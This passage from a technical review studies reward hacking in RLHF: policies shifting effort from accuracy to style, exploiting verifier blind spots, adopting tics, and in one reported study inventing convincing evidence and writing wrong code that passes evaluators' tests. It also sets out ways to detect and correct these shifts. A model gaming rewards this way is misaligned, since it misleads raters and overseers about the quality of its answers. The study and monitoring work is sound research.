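In the example so far, a unit of effort improves accuracy and style equally, but formatting is usually much easier to improve than facts. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe optimisation as a search for features that are both easy for the evaluator to reward and easy for the policy to amplify. If a unit of effort improved style twice as much as accuracy, the best split would be 80% of effort on accuracy and 20% on style, but a policy trained on the coarse evaluator would put 20% into accuracy and 80% into style. The loss in true quality would rise from 14% to 20%.

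Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows when models use tools, because pairs of tools can interact. Suppose half of all pairs do. With 10 tools there are at least 32 features to check, and with 100 tools there are over 2,500. If a developer evaluates three features per tool, coverage drops from about 92% to 12%. This calculation treats all features as equally important. A test of the finished product can also cover many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score can't contain enough information, but in the example with accuracy and style, a single score that weighted them at 0.8 and 0.2 would lead to the best split. The difficulty is getting the weights right. They report no experiments, but suggest giving the same model more tools to see whether the features that nobody evaluates get worse.

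### If the evaluator has a hard cutoff

An evaluator that detects a quarter of all accuracy gains is a reasonable model of a noisy rater, whose occasional correct judgments add up over many comparisons. An evaluator that ignores every difference below a fixed size, as in Luce's semiorders, gives the policy a different incentive.

In the worked example, accuracy starts at 9.7 (the square root of 94). Suppose the evaluator counts accuracy in full but can't detect a drop of one point or less. The policy can cut its accuracy effort from 94 to 76 units without the evaluator detecting the loss, and put the other 18 into style. The measured score rises by 6% and true quality falls by 4%. A larger cut would show up in the score, so the shift stops there.

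The policy stops cutting accuracy effort only if the evaluator keeps comparing new responses with the original ones. If the evaluator instead compares each version with the last, and one round of training can change accuracy by at most one point, the policy can make the same cut repeatedly. After three rounds, accuracy effort is down to 45 units and true quality is 17% below its starting level. This is worse than with the evaluator that registers a quarter of accuracy gains, because that evaluator gives some reward for accuracy at every step, while the one with a cutoff gives none as long as the competing responses are similar.

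### How group normalisation enlarges tiny gaps

The worked example treats small differences in score as weak incentives. One popular training method can turn them into strong ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the three accounts of Schrödinger's cat from RM-Bench formed a group, they would get these advantages:

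| Account | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.48 | −0.06 | −0.65 |
| Wrong, same length | 4.47 | −0.07 | −0.76 |
| Wrong, with an extra clause | 4.66 | +0.12 | +1.41 |

The standard deviation here divides by the group size, as in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), which applies GRPO to robots. Software that divides by one less would give −0.53, −0.62 and +1.15.

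Training would discourage the correct account almost as much as the short wrong one. It would do so even without dividing by the spread of the scores, because the correct account scores below the group average. The division makes the push about 11 times as strong. Scores a hundred times as far apart would produce the same advantages, so a prompt on which the evaluator can barely tell the responses apart counts as much in training as one on which the differences are obvious.

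Enlarging small gaps helps when they usually favor the better response and hurts when they mostly reflect noise or style. If the group contained only the correct account and the short wrong one, their advantages after the division would be +1 and −1, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction would push the policy toward the correct term as strongly as a large gap would. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, the advantages depend only on the sign of the gap.

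*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this in terms of variance. Each score is true quality plus an error, and dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt the same total variance, whether it comes from quality or error. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If true quality has a standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 0.05 on another, errors make up 6% of the variance on the first and 99% on the second, but both prompts have equal influence on the policy.

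Li and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's scores with and without the division. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge and corrects for length, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts from another benchmark. It made little difference on mathematics problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong.

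*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports the same problem in image generators and calls the enlarged gaps an "illusory advantage". *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of AI recommendation systems, calculates that when a reward is the average of 40 people's votes, the division can make one person's vote count as much as all 40. In one run, training with such rewards became unstable. But this was a worst case, and the division improved results for a smaller model in the same study.

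Developers can skip dividing by the standard deviation, and many now treat it differently. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this treatment is the main difference between GRPO and two well-known variants.

Training settings also affect how soon a policy starts to exploit a flaw. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small models on programming tasks that contained deliberate loopholes and recorded when at least half of the responses exploited one. Models that used a loophole more often before training did not always reach that point sooner. Models did reach it sooner when more responses were sampled per prompt or when the tasks were ordered from easy to hard.

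Deng and colleagues then fitted a simple simulation to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. The typical error in the predicted time was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the larger model. The method needs a detector for the loophole. Such a detector is available for tampered tests in code, but not for a wrong date that no evaluator notices.

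### Do style and substance really compete?

In the worked example, any effort the policy puts into style reduces its effort on accuracy by the same amount. But a policy might improve both, or clear formatting might even help it reason. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the economists' terms for this distinction, calling tasks substitutes if working on one makes it harder to work on the other, and complements if it makes it easier.

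Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice depends on which of these applies. If we leave out a term for risk, the best incentive for the measured task is its own value minus a correction for its effect on the unmeasured one:

incentive = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much extra measured work adds to the cost of further unmeasured work, and C₂₂ is how much extra unmeasured work adds to that cost. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the incentive for measured work should be 0.5. If the tasks are complements and the ratio is −0.5, the incentive should be 1.5. Rewarding style could therefore improve accuracy if the two are complements.

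For a policy, the competition could come from a limit on length, since a sentence of reassurance takes space that a caveat could have used. It could also come from a correlation in the policy's own responses, if the more polished ones tend to be less accurate. The formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty gives a rough way to test for this. Suppose accuracy and style each vary among the policy's responses along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. If the score gives them weights a and s, training changes average accuracy by

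(a + ρs) / β

If style and accuracy are uncorrelated, rewarding style has no effect on accuracy. Under a coarse evaluator, accuracy then improves slowly but doesn't fall. In the worked example, a and s are both 0.2, so accuracy couldn't fall at any correlation. If the evaluator registered only a tenth of accuracy gains, a would be 0.08, and accuracy would fall at correlations below −0.4.

This result is consistent with the 14% loss because the two calculations hold different things fixed. The formula fixes the strength of the penalty, β, so a larger reward for style simply moves the policy farther from the reference model. The effort example fixes the total effort. If the features are uncorrelated, each one improves with the square root of the KL divergence used for it, which matches the example's square-root returns. Developers who stop training at a set KL divergence therefore face a trade-off,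 because divergence used for style is not available for accuracy.

A developer can estimate ρ before training by sampling several responses to each prompt and checking whether the more polished ones are less accurate. A confident tone is an obvious feature to test, since Hosking and colleagues found that responses written to sound assertive were about twice as likely to contain false facts as cautious ones.

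*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for competition. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for clinical counselling on the scores of a reward model. In a second run, they used another language model to find undesirable patterns that the reward model seemed to favour, and penalised those patterns during training. The first run peaked at 3.69 on an outside benchmark and then declined to 3.37, while the run with penalties peaked at 3.92. The higher peak suggests that rewarding these patterns had limited the first run's performance on the benchmark.

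The benchmark's separate scores make this less clear. Late in training, the two runs differed by 1.14 points on communication problems typical of AI, but by only 0.19 on clinical accuracy and competence. The overall score averages five of these scores, so about half of the benefit came from better communication, which the penalties targeted directly. Some penalties also covered content, so they gave the policy information that the reward model had not supplied. The results are consistent with a modest loss of substance. Baldo and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so omitting that step is not enough to prevent a decline.

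Li and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They rewarded responses both for quality and for differing in meaning from other responses to the same prompt. Compared with training on quality alone, this raised the share of competition mathematics problems solved on the first attempt by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. They attribute the gain to wider exploration of possible solutions.

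When the researchers rewarded unusual word sequences instead, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 23.4% to 22.5%. The model had started switching languages and adding remarks about how hard the problem was, which made its wording unusual without adding any new mathematics. An extra reward seems to improve a model's solutions when the easiest way to earn it is to solve the problem differently, but to draw effort away from them when a few irrelevant sentences are enough.

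## Detecting the shift during training

A policy's training score rises whether its answers are improving or it is only getting better at pleasing the evaluator. To tell the two apart, developers need other measurements, which they can take on checkpoints, copies of the policy saved at intervals during training. Four checks are useful, roughly in this order:

1. Score each checkpoint with a stronger evaluator that plays no part in training.
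2. Track the qualities that the training evaluator judges poorly or ignores.
3. Count words, phrases and formatting across thousands of responses, and compare early checkpoints with late ones.
4. Measure again how often raters accept wrong answers, using answers from the current policy.

The first three can run automatically. The fourth needs human raters, so it is practical at only a few checkpoints.

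### Scoring checkpoints with a held-out evaluator

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions. During training, GPT-4o-mini decided which rubric criteria each response met. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with physician-written rubrics. Claude Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, so the researchers could afford to use it for these periodic tests but not to grade every training response.

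Both scores rose at first, but Claude Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising and reached 72%. In a second run on science questions, Claude Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. This is overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising but quality no longer rises with it. The medical decline was only about 3 points, and chance probably exaggerates it, because the peak is the highest of some 30 measurements. The science decline is far too large to explain this way.

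Learned reward models produce the same pattern. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), a large reward model stood in for human raters, and smaller reward models learned from its judgments. The researchers found that during reinforcement learning the gain in quality roughly followed

gain = d × (α − β log d), where d = √(KL divergence from the starting model)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient. The gain peaks when log d equals α/β − 1 and returns to zero when log d equals α/β. There, d is 2.7 times its value at the peak, so the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. If the formula holds, a policy that has just passed its peak is still much better than the model it started from, and a developer who checks regularly has time to stop training.

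Yang and colleagues treat only the divergence between the two judges' scores as evidence of overoptimization. The size of the gap is poor evidence because one judge may always be too generous by the same amount, but a constant error can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. They acknowledge that the held-out judge's errors could also change as the policy changes. If Claude Sonnet penalized lists, for example, its scores would fall as the policy wrote more of them. But the late responses had in fact deteriorated, and consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every late response to the science questions also reached the length limit, so some of the science decline may come from incomplete answers.

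A held-out judge is of little use if it shares the training judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its scores. In one run, the judge gave a bonus to responses that contained self-praise. The resulting model scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But its score on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of responses, was higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favored the model's new habits. A developer should therefore choose a held-out judge from a different model family and add at least one test that doesn't rely on a model's judgment.

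The held-out scores also have to stay out of training. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them.

### How many of the new credits are wrong

An overall score doesn't show what the policy has learned to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at individual rubric criteria. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions with two verifiers, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They compared the verifiers' judgments with those of a panel of three stronger models that took no part in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while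 the strong one agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training verifier now accepted but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

Suppose the verifier newly accepts four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3 and one of the two with weight 1. The exploitation rate is then 4/10, or 40%.

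With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when trained with the weak verifier on medical questions.

The rate can rise even when the policy gains no more wrong credits than before. If the policy gains 26 wrong credits at every checkpoint while its new correct credits fall from 40 to 14, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. This could easily happen as a policy runs out of real improvements to make. Developers should plot the number of wrong credits alongside the rate.

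The rates for the strong verifier are harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' verdicts about as well as the unanimous panel did, scoring 80.2 out of 100 to the panel's 80.5, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Some of the 15% to 21% may therefore reflect the panel's mistakes instead of the verifier's. But the rates also leave out verifier errors that only one or two of the panel models detected, because all three had to reject a criterion.

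The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds:

| Verifier's failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36% | The criterion asks for a drug's dose and its main risk, and the response gives only the dose |
| Treats something implied as stated | 35% | The criterion asks why a test is necessary, and the response only recommends the test |
| Checks at the wrong level of detail | 29% | The criterion asks for one specific mechanism, and the response discusses the general topic |

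The examples here are invented, but the shares are from the study. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. GPT-5.4, which was also on the panel, wrote the descriptions used for this classification, so another model might have divided the errors differently. Still, a developer could plant errors of these three kinds before training and see how many a verifier accepts.

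The policy trained with the weak verifier declined less on an outside test than its exploitation rate might suggest. On a sample of 1,000 prompts from the full HealthBench, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, still above where it started. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but the loss is about 20% by their figures. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316.

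### Following the qualities that a rubric leaves out

A stronger judge that uses the same rubric ignores the same omissions. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model with the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The models also rated each quality from 1 to 7.

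| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalise faults, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the criteria that require something and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on those that penalise faults. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern when one task earns nearly all the reward and the tasks compete for effort.

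The longer answers contained more false statements mainly because they contained more statements. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for required content tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were incorrect was no higher (−0.01). More false claims are still worse for a patient who might act on any one of them. But these figures don't suggest that the policy had become less knowledgeable, and a shorter answer from the same policy might have been as accurate as before.

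The ratings without a rubric probably overstate the decline. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions favour the original model. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own prompts.

In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4 as the only judge, the stronger verifier prevented more than half of the drop in the overall rating. After training on medical questions, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. But even the stronger verifier couldn't penalise faults that the rubric didn't cover.

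For routine monitoring, a developer could have a judge without the rubric rate four or five qualities separately at each checkpoint. The developer could choose the qualities with the lowest distortion index, since those are the most likely to lose effort. Separate ratings could show that factual correctness is falling while the overall score rises, a problem that a single combined rating could hide.

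### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models grade every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. For each of 300 prompts, the current policy writes ten responses with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable those responses are under the same policy, with and without the rubric in view:

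gap = average of ( log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it )

The gap is normally negative because text written with access to the rubric is more probable with the rubric than without it. At a gap of −0.2, each token is on average about 18% less probable without the rubric. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

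This works because the model can already score well on the rubric when it can see it. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it saw the criteria, while the policy trained with the weak verifier never got above 0.38 without them. Responses written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so they were a fairly steady target. Habits that raise only the verifier's score presumably do little to bring the policy closer to that target.

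The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs. Any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. With the weak verifier, both peaked around the middle of training, but the training score was still rising at or near the end.

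Stopping at the right time made little difference to quality in these runs. Across three sizes of policy, the checkpoint at the gap's peak scored at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint on the panel's score, and the checkpoint at the training score's peak scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below it. The signal would be more useful in a run like the science one by Yang and colleagues, where quality collapsed. It can't detect a fault that the rubric omits, since a policy that has fully learned an incomplete rubric has a gap of zero.

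### Counting features across many responses

Some changes cannot be detected from a single response. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and a rater would have no reason to mark it down. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which the company did not find especially alarming at the time.

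The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 80 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. If the words made no difference to the score, that figure would be about 50%.

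A small preference could have been enough to produce the increase in "goblin". Under the KL penalty formula with β at 0.1, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by 2.7, which is about the size of that increase. This β is only illustrative, and OpenAI's actual settings could be quite different.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI says this happened because some of the model's outputs became training examples for later stages, which made the habit more common everywhere. Developers should therefore also count features on prompts where the suspect reward never applied. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit too. The company had to add an instruction to its coding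 tool to suppress it.

Finding a change like this takes far more text than anyone would read. Suppose a word appears in one response in a thousand, and its frequency rises by 175%. With a one-sided 5% test, a developer needs about 7,600 responses from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the developer doesn't know which word to look for and tests 10,000 words, about 500 will pass the test by chance. With a threshold strict enough to prevent that, the developer needs about 34,000 responses per version, which is still a small number for a program to count.

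The same approach works for more serious habits if a model can label them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tracked empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. All four habits also became more common on the Marketplace benchmark.

The biases planted by Wang, Hao and colleagues show how early such counts can detect a shift. In each of eight experiments, they added a bonus of 0.5 for one superficial feature. They dated the start of exploitation to when the biased score had diverged from the score without the bonus and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The policy never adopted the feature in two runs. In the other six, exploitation started as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

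Features that tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps spread soonest. In medical answers, blessings were about equally common in good and bad responses, and the policy began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was rarer in good responses than in bad ones, and the policy began exploiting it only at step 460. This fits the earlier calculation with ρ, the correlation between style and accuracy in the policy's own responses. It also means the shortcuts a policy adopts first may be the hardest to recognise as faults, because they appear in good answers too.

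The researchers also tested automatic detectors that had access to the policy's responses and total scores but not the planted bonus. Two monitors that examined each training step in isolation detected nothing in three of the six runs. An AI agent that compared early and late checkpoints detected exploitation in all six. It placed the start within 16 steps of the reference step in five runs, and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the feature spread slowly. Because the policy learned a shortcut in all six runs, the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

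### Measuring the false positive rate again

A rater's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts, can change during training even if the rater doesn't. To measure the change, a developer has raters judge wrong answers from the policy before and after training, without telling them which version wrote each answer. With about 90 wrong answers from each version, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 48%. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, the developer needs about 1,100 from each.

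The share of wrong answers that raters miss can rise even when the policy has only improved. Suppose raters miss 30 of a policy's 100 wrong answers, and training then corrects 35 of the 70 they would have caught. Raters now miss 30 of the remaining 65, so the rate rises from 30% to 46%. To rule this out, the developer should compare answers to questions that the policy gets wrong both before and after training, and report accuracy as well.

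Wen and colleagues did both in 2024, in the best-known experiment of this kind. In the question-answering task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on a reward model fitted to human verdicts on such arguments, and another on a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. In the programming task, a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

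The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They judged both versions of the policy on 250 questions per task.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
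| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. Evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

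The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program was less convincing but passed 58.3% of the full set.

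The researchers also tried a check that takes fewer resources, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. It did little better than guessing on these policies, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### How well the 2024 result holds up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. The policy received only the opening of the passage. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original setup with the general reward model, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.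 Under these conditions, a policy has almost no way to raise its reward except by arguing more persuasively.

The critics then gave the full passage to both models, switched to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the training score rose. Access to the full passage evidently explains most of the gain in accuracy. Changing the model or prompts was enough to stop the decline, which suggests the original result was fragile.

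In a reply printed with another version of the critique, members of the original team say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They say that withholding the passage imitated people who lack the time to check a long article, and that training software commonly cuts long inputs. The first point has some merit, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But the human evaluators could search the passage for a quotation, and the reward models could not. Imitating hurried readers is also no reason for the policy itself to lack the information it needed. The paper had presented its method as standard RLHF without mentioning either restriction.

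The critics reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluations. Their policy still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before. The 24.1-point rise is not a fair estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF, but the rerun doesn't show that the effect is zero.

The programming result is stronger, but it also has problems. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The study had only 10 evaluators, and the p-value for the rise in their error rates was 0.049.

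The choice of reward matters more. A developer with the full set of tests would use all of them, not just the two easiest. The evaluators' own tests were also similar to those two, so a policy trained to pass simple tests was likely to get incorrect programs past the evaluators. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a reward and human raters miss the same errors, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

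In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded programs only for passing every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The policy, the problems and the ten-minute limit were the same, so the coarse reward probably caused most of the difference.

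## Correcting for length and style

A developer who sees a policy's answers getting longer or more confident can try to remove the evaluator's style bias and train again. This rarely makes the evaluator better at spotting factual errors. It can also do harm, because length sometimes reflects quality, and training that stops rewarding one style feature may start to favour another.

### How preference data teaches style

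Style bias begins in the preference labels. Wang and colleagues cite figures in *Patterning in Practice* showing that the longer response wins 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. A reward model that could detect only length would learn from a 60% win rate to score the longer response about 0.4 points higher.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the winning and losing responses in four preference datasets. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose longer responses and those with bold text, lists or exclamation marks. GPT-4 usually had stronger preferences and, unlike people, also favoured emojis and links. Better answers may contain more of these features, so the researchers also removed a feature from responses that had it and had evaluators compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the feature 89.5% of the time for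 bold text, 87% for emojis and 76% for lists.

A reward model can learn to prefer lists or bold text from very little data. In one experiment, a reward model trained on pairs without any lists chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the winner had a list and the loser was the same response without it raised the figure to 71.5% when they equaled 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%. This may be partly because no other pairs contained the feature, so nothing in the data counted against it.

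The researchers then used these reward models to train policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to pairs of winning and losing responses without a reinforcement learning step. Every policy used more bold text and lists than before, even the one whose reward model was trained only on the filtered data.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how much evaluators' preferences differ from people's when answers vary in length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites that differed mainly in the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

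Four reward models trained on the public Skywork dataset disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Three AI judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The Skywork data contains only mild versions of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models apparently amplified a slight imbalance in the data into a strong preference.

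These comparisons use human judgments as the standard, although people have style biases too. Models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, and the reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15%. That agreement doesn't show that the lists improved the answers.

### When length is a fair sign of quality

Raters and reward models should reward extra length only when it adds something readers need, such as the steps of a derivation, or a drug's main risk as well as its dose. To check whether it does, a developer can shorten answers without removing content and have experts compare the versions.

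The result will depend on the kind of prompt. If a request is harmless, a full answer is usually much longer than a refusal, so length is a good sign of which is better. In the medical training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, longer answers were more complete but contained more false claims, so length was a sign of both higher and lower quality.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty would favour flattery on prompts like these.

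### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

corrected score = score − α × length

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested a common version that subtracts one point per 1,000 characters. Choosing the penalty α is difficult because reward models use different scales. Skywork V1 scored two correct answers to the Wimbledon question 18 points apart, so a one-point penalty would hardly affect its scores. ArmoRM scored the same two answers about 0.05 apart, so the penalty would outweigh almost everything else.

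The researchers' own method estimates the correction from the scores. It treats each score as the sum of a part that reflects quality and a part that depends only on length. It fits a smooth curve to the average score at each length across many responses, then subtracts the curve from the scores. If responses of 2,000 characters average 3.0 and responses of 1,000 characters average 2.2, a response of the longer length must outscore one of the shorter length by more than 0.8 to rank above it. The method needs no retraining, and calibrating 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

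Calibration raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models, while the fixed penalty raised it by 2.2. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02 with calibration and to 0.21 with the penalty. Huang and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on the corrected scores. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with one reward model.

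| Scores used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average length (characters) | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| With penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Calibrated | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |

Both corrections kept answers close to their original length and recovered more than half of the benchmark loss.

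Calibration assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. Where they are better, subtracting the whole curve removes information about quality. The method therefore includes a constant that lets a developer subtract only part of the curve.

Calibration can also remove the overall correlation between reward and length but leave one among responses to the same prompt. Suppose harder questions get longer answers and lower scores, but the longer answers to any one question score higher. These two patterns can cancel out, making the overall correlation zero. Reinforcement learning and DPO favour the higher-scoring responses to each prompt, so the policy would still learn to write longer ones.

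Lamparth and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind when they retested the calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the overall correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models favoured shorter answers after calibration, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. When the reward models were used to pick the best of several responses, calibration lowered the AlpacaEval win rate in two cases and raised it in two others. It also reduced one model's accuracy on the mathematics problems by 3.6 points.

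### Pairs that separate length from content

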